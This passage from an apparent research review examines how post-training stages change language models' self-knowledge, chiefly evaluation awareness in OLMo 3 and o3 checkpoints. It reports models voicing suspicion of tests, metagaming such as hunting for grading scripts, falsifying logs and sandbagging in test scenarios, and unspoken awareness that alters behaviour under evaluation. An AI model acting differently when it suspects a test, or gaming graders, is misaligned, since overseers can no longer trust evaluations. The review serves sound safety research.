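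Reasoning models were also more likely to be missing from the data. DeepSeek-R1 had no capability score because its long answers to GPQA were unstable. Wang and colleagues also left out Kimi-K2.6 and two Nemotron-3 models because they gave too few usable answers or reasoned without stopping. GPT-5 gave valid verdicts on only 20% of the R-Judge records. A model that reasons without stopping may be unusually bad at judging when it has done enough, so leaving such models out could make reasoning models' self-knowledge look better than it is.

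### Patterns across models

The clearest reported trend is in evaluation awareness, the part of situational awareness that involves recognizing a test. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) examined 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. For each layer of a model, the researchers averaged the activations on prompts that suggested a test and on prompts that suggested ordinary use, and used the difference between the two averages as a probe. They then measured how well the probe separated 400 new prompts of both kinds. Each model's score was the distance of its best layer's AUROC from 0.5. This score rose with model size roughly as a power law, meaning that multiplying the size by a given factor always multiplies the score by the same amount.

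The trend provides little evidence about reasoning training. The study used parameter count in place of a capabilities score, and most of its models were ordinary instruction-tuned ones, so it could not estimate c. The method may also favor large models, because they have more layers from which to pick the best probe. Only two of the models were Llama models, and only one was a GPT-OSS model. The researchers left out Qwen models, whose scores did not rise with size, because of their unusual results and possible exposure to the test data. Since the score cannot exceed 0.5, the power law must fail at some size, which limits its use for forecasting.

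A probe that detects a difference between prompts does not show that the model can use or report it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six measures of evaluation awareness across 37 open models. Only one of the 15 pairwise correlations was significant. It linked detecting tests to lower resistance to harmful requests, and controlling for model size barely changed it. The probe signal was unrelated to whether models detected tests in their behavior (correlation −0.11). A positive c for one of these measures would therefore be almost no evidence about the others.

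Combining many kinds of self-knowledge into one score can hide declines in some of them. *AwarenessBench* (2026) measured a range of cognitive functions and found that monitoring one's own cognition and forming a stable self-image got worse as overall awareness rose. The benchmark's scores also correlated imperfectly with GPQA and with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. But noise alone prevents a perfect correlation. If two tests have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, their correlation cannot be expected to exceed √(0.8 · 0.7) ≈ 0.75, even if they measure the same thing. The paper concludes that models won't greatly surpass humans in awareness without training aimed at it, but this is hard to establish without comparing models trained with and without that aim.

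In Variengien's experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5 gave similarly low estimates of their own capability, an example of greater capability without better self-knowledge. Without a system prompt, the models knew their family but not their tier or version. Access to the web and to coding tools, which they could use to test their own abilities, hardly changed their estimates. Most of the change came when a model learned its training cutoff and inferred that it must be newer than that date.

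Variengien did not compare models before and after reasoning training, so the results cannot show what that training does, but they do show a problem with the regression. If every model gives the same estimate E, and E is lower than each model's capability score C, the error is C − E. Each extra unit of capability then adds a unit of error, so self-knowledge appears to fall as capability rises, even though the models' beliefs about themselves are identical. Noise in C makes this worse because C is on both sides of the equation, so a model that gets a high capability score by luck also gets a lower self-knowledge score. Researchers can avoid this by using the estimate itself as the outcome and checking whether it rises with capability.

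Lindsey's concept injection study, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives some support to both capability and training as causes. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best of the nine released Claude models. At the most favorable layer and strength, Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials, and none of the nine models reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Among the other seven models, performance did not correlate strongly with capability, so the link between capability and performance depends heavily on two closely related models, which were also the newest.

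Lindsey also tested base models, and none did better than their false alarms would explain. Further tests used variants of the released models with the same pretraining but different post-training, meant to make them refuse less. Some older Claude models had been reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and their variants did better. The variants of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 all named injected concepts significantly more often than they raised false alarms, although some other variants raised many false alarms. Because each variant shares its pretraining with the released model, any difference between them must come from post-training, and here it may partly reflect willingness to answer. Lindsey leaves open whether the differences among the released models come from pretraining, post-training or both.

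## Measuring self-knowledge at each stage of training

Comparing checkpoints of a single model avoids several problems with a regression across models. The checkpoints share an architecture, a size and a pretraining history, so none of these can explain why a later checkpoint scores higher than an earlier one. Differences in pretraining data quality (U) biased the regression's estimate of the direct effect, but U is constant across the post-training checkpoints of one model, so that bias disappears. A general capability gain could still explain the higher score, because later checkpoints are usually better at most tasks.

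*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) compared training checkpoints of one 7-billion-parameter model on a property other than self-knowledge, the tendency to pursue power or resources as a means to other goals. The researchers gave all 16 checkpoints the same 76 tasks, with the same system prompt and scoring. A second AI judge rescored every response, in case the first judge favored the style of particular checkpoints.

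### The OLMo 3 checkpoints

Developers rarely release the checkpoints needed for such a study. The main exception is OLMo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the models were trained, and the team released the training data and many intermediate checkpoints. The base model is first pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. It is then "midtrained" on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve skills such as mathematics and coding, and after that trained to handle long documents.

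The reasoning version, OLMo 3 Think, continues with SFT on about 2.3 million examples, then DPO, then RLVR. The developers released the 32-billion-parameter model after 750 steps of RLVR and continued the same run to 2,300 steps, which produced OLMo 3.1 Think. Its benchmark scores changed as follows:

| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After 750 steps of RLVR | After 2,300 steps of RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
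| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |

How much capability RLVR added depends heavily on the benchmark. Judged by MMLU, it hardly changed the model, while the IFBench score nearly doubled.

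The training data is public, so a researcher can also see which facts about itself the model could have copied from it. The SFT data includes 290 prompts about OLMo's identity, and the developers removed responses that mentioned other AI developers or cutoff dates. A test of whether OLMo can state its own name would mostly measure whether those steps worked.

For the OLMo 3 RL-Zero models, the developers skipped SFT and DPO and applied reinforcement learning directly to the 7-billion-parameter base model, training separate versions for mathematics, code, instruction following and a general mix. Post-training included no example responses, so imitation of such examples cannot explain any gain in self-knowledge over the base model.

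An RL-Zero model may still imitate other models, because midtraining already includes chains of thought they wrote. For one dataset, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini wrote reasoning for tasks meant to exercise seven skills, one of which the developers call "self-awareness". The tasks were mathematics and programming problems, so the term probably refers to monitoring one's own reasoning rather than knowing that one is an AI. Training on this data could still affect tests of calibration. The right comparison for an RL-Zero model is therefore its own base model, which had the same midtraining.

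Comparing the RL-Zero models with the base model may also come close to matching capability. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that the RL-Zero models solved 49% to 61% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems on the first attempt. The base model solved 56% and OLMo 3 Think solved 93%. RL-Zero and the base model are therefore about level on this benchmark, though they might differ on harder problems. Comparing RL-Zero with Think would mix the effect of imitation with a large difference in capability.

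### Evaluation awareness from pretraining to RLVR

Most work on self-knowledge in these checkpoints concerns evaluation awareness. In *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety* (2026), Aranguri and Bloom, working with the interpretability company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, counted how often models state in their chain of thought that they may be in a test. About 3% to 6% of responses contained such a statement, and those responses refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often than the rest. The rate nearly doubled from OLMo 3 Think to OLMo 3.1 Think, which differs only in having had about three more weeks of RLVR.

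Bharadwaj and Kirk followed up on this result in June 2026, in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*. They took 444 prompts from five safety benchmarks, mostly harmful requests and attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and sampled 8 responses to each prompt at every checkpoint. An AI judge read the chain of thought and counted a response only if it could quote a passage in which the model considered that it might be in a test.

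At the end of pretraining, about 1.2% of chains of thought contained verbalized evaluation awareness. The rate was much higher during SFT, although it declined slightly as SFT went on. It fell sharply at the one DPO checkpoint the developers released. Across the ten RLVR checkpoints that Bharadwaj and Kirk tested, from step 50 to step 2,300, the rate rose by about 1.5 times on average. It rose by 2 to 2.5 times on Fortress, which has the most realistic prompts and drew the fewest such statements.

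The low figure for pretraining was measured before midtraining. A commenter on the post noticed that the chart comparing stages shows the finished base model at about 15%. In a follow-up test described in the comments, most of this increase came from the long-document stage. The test was a quick check, but it suggests that much of the verbalized awareness appeared before any post-training.

Sampling noise is a concern for single benchmarks. Responses to the same prompt resemble each other, so each point on the chart is worth only about 200 independent responses. If the rate on one benchmark rose from 10% to 15%, the difference would be about 1.5 standard errors. A rise on all five benchmarks is harder to attribute to sampling noise. But the rates on different benchmarks tended to rise and fall together between checkpoints, which suggests that the model itself fluctuated during training. More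 prompts would not remove these fluctuations, and the ratio of the last rate to the first depends partly on where in a fluctuation those two checkpoints fell.

A bigger problem is that every prompt came from a safety benchmark, so the model was never wrong to suspect a test. A model that voiced this suspicion about everything it read would score 100%. The rise during RLVR could therefore reflect a lower threshold for voicing suspicion rather than a better ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use. Adding ordinary prompts would let researchers measure each checkpoint's false-alarm rate and use AUROC or d′ to separate the two possibilities. The judge also counted remarks that a user might be testing the AI's limits, which is not the same as recognizing an evaluation by researchers.

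### What the training data explains

Bharadwaj and Kirk also looked for verbalized awareness in the training data. They found 6,735 safety prompts that appear in both the SFT and DPO datasets, and applied the same judge to the responses.

| Response to the shared prompts | Model that wrote it | Share with verbalized awareness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT example | DeepSeek-R1 | 21% |
| DPO, preferred response | Qwen3-32B | 8% |
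| DPO, rejected response | Qwen3-0.6B | 1.6% |

About one in five SFT examples include suspicion of being tested, so imitation is a convincing explanation for the high rate during that stage. The evidence is still correlational, and the datasets were for the 7-billion-parameter model, while the checkpoints came from the 32-billion-parameter one. The two SFT mixtures are nearly the same, so the mismatch probably matters little.

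The fall during DPO is harder to explain. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that the model learned to voice suspicion less often because even the preferred responses did so less often than the SFT examples. However, DPO rewards the difference between preferred and rejected responses, and the preferred ones voiced suspicion more often. Commenters used a simplified model to show why this matters. Suppose that responses differ only in whether they contain a statement of suspicion, and that the preferred and rejected responses are independent of each other. Let q be the model's rate of such statements before DPO, p its rate afterwards, and a and b the rates in the preferred and rejected responses. The DPO loss is then lowest when

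logit(p) = logit(q) + [logit(a) − logit(b)] / β

where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)) and β is a positive setting that controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. With a = 8% and b = 1.6%, the term in brackets is about 1.7, so the rate should rise for any β. It fell instead, which means that something outside this simple model was at work. Real responses differ in many ways at once, and DPO may have suppressed a style of reasoning in which these statements were common.

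General capability does not predict the fall in verbalized awareness either, since scores in mathematics, logic and programming all rose by 4 to 6 points at DPO. If greater capability tends to raise verbalized awareness, another effect of DPO must have outweighed that tendency.

During RLVR the model has no example responses to copy, so the data analysis does not explain the second rise. The developers did not release the responses the model wrote during this stage, so outside researchers cannot check whether responses that mentioned tests earned more reward.

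RLVR may have revived a habit from SFT that DPO had suppressed but not removed. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model already writes at least occasionally, so the earlier stages may still matter. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a suitable test, in which researchers fine-tune copies of a model toward or away from a behavior and then give them all the same reinforcement learning.

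Alternatively, thinking about the grader may have helped the model earn reward, which would be self-modeling pressure. The largest benchmark gain between steps 750 and 2,300 was on IFBench, where responses must satisfy exact, checkable constraints. A habit of considering what a checker will accept could help with such tasks, but a general gain in reasoning could produce the same scores.

### Capability training in o3

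Stronger evidence about reinforcement learning comes from OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In March 2026, Schoen of Apollo Research and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI reported results from checkpoints in a part of o3's capability training that came before any safety or alignment training. The share of responses to alignment tests in which the model said the scenario might be testing its alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training contained no alignment tests. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero.

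The zero on capability tests makes this result more informative than the one for OLMo, because a claim to be in an alignment test would be a false alarm there. The model became better at making the claim in the right place, rather than simply making it everywhere. But the two kinds of test look very different, so a model that had only improved at reading might show the same pattern.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya also measured a broader category they call metagaming, which covers all reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight that goes beyond the story in the prompt. Metagaming rose on both alignment and capability tests.

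One control reverses the incentive in a test of deliberate underperformance. In the original version, the prompt tells the model that it is being evaluated and that scoring above a certain threshold will block its deployment. In the reversed version, scoring below the threshold blocks deployment. The researchers tried many definitions of evaluation awareness for this test, and awareness rose significantly over training only in the original version.

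Both versions mention an evaluation, so a growing tendency to comment on evaluations in general would have raised the rate in both. The control rules out that explanation, but not a gain in general capability. A high score conflicts with deployment only in the original version, so a better reasoner has more to work out there. In the reversed version, the obvious strategy is to answer correctly.

The second control is for the length of the chain of thought, since a longer text has more room for a remark about tests. If each 1,000 tokens had a 2% chance of containing such a remark, a chain of 10,000 tokens would contain one about 18% of the time. Longer reasoning alone could then produce most of the rise. But in a scenario that gives the model an incentive to falsify logs, metagaming rose steadily while the number of reasoning tokens stayed about the same. Length therefore cannot explain the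 increase in that scenario, though it may contribute in others.

The researchers' definition of metagaming also includes reasoning that is wrong about how the test works. For example, a model might correctly recognize an alignment test but wrongly conclude that it rewards following every instruction. In the o3 transcripts, the model often used the name of the safety organization Redwood Research for almost anything related to deception, evaluation or alignment. It also searched for grading scripts that it only assumed were there. The 20.6% figure counts statements, so it does not measure how much the model knew about its situation.

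The researchers confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of the assistant's turns in a sample of real ChatGPT traffic. None of the confirmed cases showed awareness that the model was in deployment. The sample came from production models rather than the o3 checkpoints, so these rates cannot serve as a false-alarm rate for the training study.

### A different account of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Alignment training, as well as capability training, may raise evaluation awareness. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, said that evaluation awareness in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 came mostly from alignment training. Hobbhahn presented this as a personal understanding and asked a listener to correct it if it was wrong. This is weaker evidence than measurements at successive checkpoints, but the o3 results do not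 contradict it. Hobbhahn suggested that o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have different forms of evaluation awareness.

According to Hobbhahn, some alignment training at least doubled evaluation awareness in OpenAI's o3, too. Awareness rose in one training run even though the researchers had removed examples that voiced it from the training material. Copying explicit statements therefore cannot explain that rise, although the remaining examples might have encouraged it in less obvious ways.

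### What a model represents and what it says

A model's chain of thought can include certain statements more often without any change in what the model recognizes. Researchers can use probes to partly check for this. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared probe results with statements at four stages of OLMo 3: the base model, SFT, DPO and the finished Think model.

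Their probe was a direction in the network's activations, calculated with the same method as in the earlier study of evaluation awareness and model size. They took 16 pairs of prompts with the same content, one suggesting a real user and the other an evaluator, and averaged the difference in activations between the two. They then tested whether a new prompt's position along this direction separated real conversations from questions in MASK, an honesty benchmark.

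The base models already showed some separation, which improved at SFT and changed little after that. The directions found at SFT, DPO and the final stage were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998, where 1 means the same direction. Their similarity to the base model's direction was much lower, at 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger one.

Heidari and colleagues measured statements by sampling 3,000 responses to MASK questions at each stage. GPT-5.4 scored each one 0 for no awareness, 1 for weak or ambiguous signs, 2 for explicit awareness, or 3 for strategic adaptation to a test.

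| Stage | 7B: any sign (score 1 to 3) | 7B: score 2 or 3 | 32B: any sign (score 1 to 3) | 32B: score 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| SFT | 3.7% | 0.2% | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| DPO | 2.5% | 0.2% | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| Think | 3.2% | 0.2% | 6.1% | 0.1% |

The larger model shows no fall at the DPO stage, whereas Bharadwaj and Kirk found one in the same model. Heidari and colleagues used different prompts, a different judge and a limit of 1,024 tokens per response, which would often have cut off a long chain of thought. The rubric matters even more, because nearly all of the increase after the base model consists of weak or ambiguous signs. If only scores of 2 and 3 count, the base models have the highest rates, though these are based on at most 16 responses each.

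From DPO to the final stage, signs of awareness in the larger model rose from 3.8% to 6.1%, while the probe direction stayed almost the same. This is consistent with RLVR making the model more likely to report something it already represented. But the probe scores barely predicted which responses would show awareness. Their rank correlation stayed below 0.19 in every model and layer, and a random direction did about as well in most models. The probe may have been stable because it measured something other than what leads the model to show awareness in its responses.

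Heidari and colleagues also pushed the activations toward the "evaluation" end of the direction while the model generated text. This raised the average judge score by as much as 0.7 points in the smaller Think model and 0.2 in the larger one, so the direction can influence the model's output. The effect grew from stage to stage in the smaller model but was strongest in the base version of the larger one, so it is not a simple measure of how awareness develops.

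Probes also need refitting at each checkpoint. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, researchers fitted a probe to a base model and tracked its accuracy through reinforcement learning on code. The original probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the accuracy of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. Using the original probe throughout would have roughly doubled the measured loss.

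Post-training can improve or worsen a model's use of information it already represents. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a human or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, and post-training made the answers worse, lowering d′ by 0.34 on average. In the two models with checkpoints for each stage, the change in authorship judgments occurred during SFT. When Laubrock asked whether negated statements were true, post-training improved the answers of several models that already represented the truth. Neither task tests self-knowledge, but scores on a self-knowledge test can also rise or fall because post-training changes how a model uses what it already represents.

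### When awareness goes unspoken

A drop in verbalized awareness is ambiguous, because the model may still recognize the test but no longer mention it. This could have happened to OLMo during DPO. It could also have happened to o3 in the log scenario, where metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the end of capability training and deployment, and falsification and similar misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they cannot yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or learned not to verbalize its reasoning about oversight. In the underperformance test, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% over the same period, so an average over scenarios would hide large changes in both directions.

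Researchers can study unspoken awareness in models trained to react visibly to tests. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams used models trained to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often when a prompt looked like an evaluation. They resampled parts of the chain of thought until no detectable statement of awareness remained. One model still used type hints 7.0% more often in evaluations, and a smaller one did so 65.3% more often.

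That experiment removed the statements from the text, so it does not show how much models leave unsaid on their own. A short project at UK AISI set out to measure this in similar models by comparing how much more they used type hints in evaluations with the evaluation awareness they voiced in the chain of thought. Chain length also matters, because a training stage that shortens the chain leaves less room for such statements, even if the model recognizes tests as well as before.

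A low rate of statements also does not mean the model cannot make them. In a study of logits as a measure of evaluation awareness, Aranguri found a chance of about 97% that at least one response in 100 would voice that awareness. A prompt needs to draw such a statement in only 3.5% of responses to reach that chance. Small changes in the rate between checkpoints are then changes in how often the model says something it could say at every checkpoint.

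Other tools translate activations into written explanations. A report in the Transformer Circuits Thread describes one that finds signs of evaluation awareness more often in test transcripts than in real use, and less often after researchers make the tests more realistic. Both results are reassuring, but nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so the tool's developers could not check its output against known answers.

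### Why a stage is not a single cause

Each new training stage changes the data, the objective and the amount of training at once, so any of these could explain a change in self-knowledge between SFT and DPO. Comparing OLMo 3 Think with OLMo 3.1 Think isolates the amount of training, because the later model had more of the same RLVR on the same data. However, this comparison cannot show which feature of RLVR matters.

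Data can also move a change from one stage to another. Karouzos and colleagues compared OLMo 3 Think with OLMo 3 Instruct, a version that answers without a long chain of thought. Both go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, but on different data. They measured how varied the models' answers were, as a percentage of the variety in the base model's answers:

| Version | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change in reinforcement learning |
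|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 |

DPO removed almost a quarter of the variety in Instruct but little in Think, because SFT had already removed so much of Think's variety. A researcher who studied only Think would therefore conclude that DPO hardly affects variety. The fall in OLMo's evaluation awareness at DPO may similarly depend on the high rate after SFT, and DPO might have no such effect on a model whose SFT data never mentioned tests. Think and Instruct are also not fully separate, since the developers began Instruct's SFT from Think's SFT checkpoint.

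Earlier training stages can affect later ones even when the checkpoints look equally capable. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares models that began RLVR after SFT with models that began it after on-policy distillation (OPD), in which a teacher model corrects the student's own text. The SFT models started RLVR with only slightly higher accuracy and stopped improving by step 100, whereas the OPD models were still improving at step 260. Self-knowledge may likewise develop differently in models that start a stage with similar scores.

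General capability gains might also explain a rise in self-knowledge during training. A correlation between self-knowledge and benchmark scores over, say, ten RLVR checkpoints can't settle this, because any two quantities that rise steadily during a run are highly correlated, whether or not one causes the other. Comparing changes between neighboring checkpoints is more informative. If verbalized awareness dips at a checkpoint where benchmark scores keep rising, something other than capability caused the dip. This comparison requires benchmarks precise enough to detect small changes, and preferably several training runs.

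Different kinds of self-knowledge can change differently during training. Verbalized evaluation awareness fell at the DPO stage in Bharadwaj and Kirk's study, but *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) links DPO to better-than-chance detection of injected concepts in an OLMo model.

Finally, few checkpoints are public. Outsiders cannot repeat the o3 analysis because OpenAI has not released the checkpoints. Even for OLMo 3, only one DPO checkpoint is public, so nobody can tell whether the fall in awareness was gradual or sudden. The public SFT checkpoints also miss the earliest steps, when verbalized awareness may have changed fastest. To fill that gap, cbai-eval-awareness' *OLMo-3-32B SFT* repeats the first 100 steps of SFT with the original data in the original order and saves the model every 25 steps.

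## Retraining with one ingredient added or removed

Released checkpoints differ in several ways at once, but a researcher who retrains a model decides what differs. If two copies start from the same checkpoint and their training differs in one ingredient, the gap in self-knowledge between them is

S_A − S_B = b(g_A − g_B) + (d_A − d_B)

where, as before, g is the gain in capability, b is the self-knowledge that each unit of it brings, and d is the direct effect of training. A difference in capability could explain the gap, because an ingredient that improves self-knowledge may also make the model better at everything else. An ablation, in which a researcher removes or replaces one ingredient, can show that the ingredient matters. Showing that its effect is direct also takes a measurement of capability in every copy.

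### Preference pairs and injected concepts

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports the main ablation of this kind. It measures how well a model detects injected concepts by subtracting the false-alarm rate on trials without an injection from the detection rate on trials with one. A model that always answers "yes" or always answers "no" therefore scores zero.

The researchers began with the released checkpoints of OLMo-3.1-32B Instruct. The base model and the SFT checkpoint often reported injections when there were none, and the SFT checkpoint scored −11.5 points. The DPO checkpoint was the first with a higher detection rate than false-alarm rate. It scored +9.8 points with almost no false alarms, so it detected about one injection in ten.

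To find out which part of DPO was responsible, the researchers retrained the SFT checkpoint themselves on 5,000 preference pairs. They used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original network unchanged. For a response y to a prompt x, let

r(y) = log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)

be the amount by which training has raised the log probability of y above its value in the starting model π₀. The DPO loss for a preferred response w and a rejected response l is then

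loss = −log σ(β · [r(w) − r(l)])

where σ is the logistic function and β again sets how closely the model stays to its starting point. The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred response makes everything in it more likely, including whatever it has in common with the rejected one.

| Training | Detections minus false alarms (points) | Injections noticed and named |
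|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | +14.4 | 7.0% |
| Another contrastive loss, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model | +14.3 | 6.8% |
| DPO without the starting model in the loss | +12.8 | 5.8% |
| DPO on the base model, skipping SFT | +8.4 | 2.4% |
| DPO with preferred and rejected responses shuffled | +0.6 | 3.6% |
| SFT on preferred responses | −13.5 | 4.6% |
| SFT on preferred responses, with a penalty for drifting | −15.6 | 4.8% |
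| SFT on rejected responses | −16.2 | 4.6% |
| DPO with preferred and rejected responses swapped | −21.8 | 1.0% |

Shuffling the preference labels keeps the texts and the loss the same but removes any consistent preference, and the gain disappears. SFT on the preferred responses alone does no better than the original SFT checkpoint. The gain therefore seems to depend on the contrast between better and worse answers.

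The gap of 27.9 points between standard DPO and SFT on preferred responses overstates the gain in detection, because a model with a negative score could reach zero by answering "no" every time. Only the 14.4 points above zero require the model to distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one. The negative scores may come partly from the grading. The AI judge counts an incoherent answer as a failure to detect, and a strong injection can make answers incoherent. This lowers the detection rate of a model that readily says "yes" without lowering its false alarm rate. The share of injections that the model both noticed and named rose much less, from 4.6% to 7.0%.

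The effect also depends on β. The retrained OLMo model scored +14.4 with β at 0.1, +5.8 at 0.01 and −0.3 at 0.5. When the researchers applied DPO to the base version of Gemma3-27B, their best result was +4.6, and the β that had worked best for OLMo, 0.1, gave −4.9. Google's own post-trained version scored +38.2. The researchers suspect that Google's recipe includes other stages or data that matter. DPO can evidently produce some detection, but it may explain only a little of Gemma's ability.

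### What the preference data rules out

The pairs came from eight domains, and the researchers also varied which domains they trained on. Leaving out any one domain still gave a score between +8.3 and +14.2. Training on a single domain gave scores from +3.8 (safety) to +14.9 (multilingual text). The paper's main text concludes that every domain is sufficient and none is necessary, but the caption of its results table says that none is necessary or sufficient. The scores fit the main text better, except that the score for safety alone, +3.8 ± 2.7, is barely distinguishable from zero.

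These results make imitation an unlikely explanation. A model cannot copy descriptions of its internal states from answers to mathematics problems, but training on mathematics pairs alone gave +7.8, and training on code pairs alone gave +8.3. The gain also does not depend on safety examples in which an assistant denies having feelings, because the score was still +11.5 after all the safety data was removed.

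The case for self-modeling pressure is nearly as weak. Training a model to prefer good translations to bad ones doesn't obviously reward it for representing itself. Detection looks more like a by-product of learning to prefer better answers in general. Such learning might, for example, teach the model not to assert things without grounds. That would reduce false alarms on any question, including questions about injected thoughts, but it would not by itself produce detections.

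General capability is the obvious remaining explanation, and the paper reports no general benchmark scores for the retrained models. Differences in capability would produce roughly the observed order of results, since correctly labeled pairs should improve a model, shuffled pairs should do little, and swapped pairs should make it worse. But SFT on good answers probably didn't leave the model far less capable than DPO did. If the two differed by 2 points on a general benchmark, each point would have to raise detection by about 14 points for capability to explain the whole gap. That seems implausible, but the 2-point difference is a guess. Running a few benchmarks on the saved models would take little work and settle most of the question.

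None of this was reasoning training. But OLMo 3 Think also goes through DPO, and other reasoning models may too. Researchers who compare such a model with its SFT checkpoint could mistake an effect of the preference pairs for an effect of reinforcement learning.

### Willingness to report

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tests whether a learned habit of denying thoughts hides an ability to detect injected concepts. It identifies the direction in Gemma's activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Earlier work had shown that a direction of this kind controls whether a model refuses. Removing the direction while the model was running, without training the model to introspect, raised detection of injected concepts from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%.

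A lower threshold for saying "yes" could account for this entire rise. In the terms of signal detection theory, the model's sensitivity after the change was

d′ = z(0.638) − z(0.073) ≈ 1.8

Its sensitivity before the change depends on a false-alarm rate too low to measure precisely. If the true rate was 0.1%, which a test could easily record as zero, then

d′ = z(0.108) − z(0.001) ≈ 1.9

On that assumption, detections rose sixfold, but the model became no better at telling whether anything had been injected. A study that counted only detections would have reported a large gain in self-knowledge.

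The same intervention helped four other models, though by very different amounts. In OLMo, the average gain was negligible at the injection strength used for Gemma. Removing a random direction of the same size generally didn't help, so the effect is specific to refusal.

Training can have a similar effect. The researchers used DPO to fine-tune five post-trained models on about 1,000 pairs in which the preferred answer affirmed some functional counterpart of an internal state and the rejected answer denied it. At the injection strength used for Gemma, all five models detected injections better than before, with few extra false alarms. Training on pairs where the preferred answer was only emotional in style produced many false alarms. Reasoning training could also raise detection scores if it incidentally weakened a model's habit of denying inner states.

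Post-training probably changes more than willingness. In the post-trained Gemma model, the researchers identified network features that promote the answer "no" and shut down when an injection occurs. Restoring fewer than 200 of them to their normal activity during an injection cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. The shutdown was much weaker in the base model, which suggests that post-training builds part of the mechanism. However, the tool used to identify these features was trained on the post-trained model, so it may describe the base model less well.

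### Training models directly for self-knowledge

A positive control, meaning a model trained directly for self-knowledge, shows what a targeted gain looks like on the chosen measures. If a test misses the gain in such a model, it is unlikely to detect a subtler one after reasoning training.

In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) made positive controls from small Llama models. They trained each model to find which of ten sentences had received an injection, a task like that of Rubin and colleagues. Each of the three passes through training used only 1,000 examples. The table shows accuracy under the best training condition for this task, averaged over many layers and injection strengths. Chance accuracy is 10%.

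| Model | Locating the injection, before | After | MMLU, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6% | 60.6% | 49.1% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3B | 14.4% | 34.7% | not reported | not reported |
| Llama 8B | 16.8% | 28.3% | 69.6% | 67.7% |

The 1-billion-parameter model gained 51 points on the self-knowledge test and lost 2.4 on MMLU. Unless greater capability worsens self-knowledge, the loss of capability cannot explain the gain, so the direct effect d must be at least 51 points.

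Other versions of the training lowered MMLU scores more. When training always injected at the same layer, MMLU fell to 43.6% in the smallest model and 61.8% in the largest, and the models learned to locate injections less well. Hahami and colleagues describe the effect on general capability as negligible. That is fair for most conditions, but a loss of 7.8 points is not negligible.

Before training, the two larger models could already locate the injection every time at their best combination of layer and strength. Training widened the range of injections they could locate. The smallest model had located the injection only 15.4% of the time at its best combination, so it may have learned something new.

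Hahami and colleagues also argue that the skill transferred to a task the model had not practiced, choosing which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. The smallest model's average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing, although the trained model was always right at its best setting.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports a larger gain from a smaller change, a single trained vector added to Gemma's activations at one layer. The vector raised detection of concepts not used in training by about 75 points, with no false alarms. But this gain in one kind of self-knowledge came with losses in two others. When a researcher had written one of the model's earlier replies, the model caught this 36.3% of the time without the vector and 16.1% with it. The model also became less likely to mention, in its chain of thought, a hint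 that had changed its answer. Its replies to these tests were about half as long as before, and the researchers think it had learned a short, assertive style of answering.

Accurate self-reports can also rest on the wrong information. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to report the activation of a single neuron at a given word. On new text, the reports of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model correlated strongly with the real activations. But when the researchers replaced the activation with a random value, the reports for neurons in late layers mostly did not track the new value. The model had apparently inferred the usual activation from other information.

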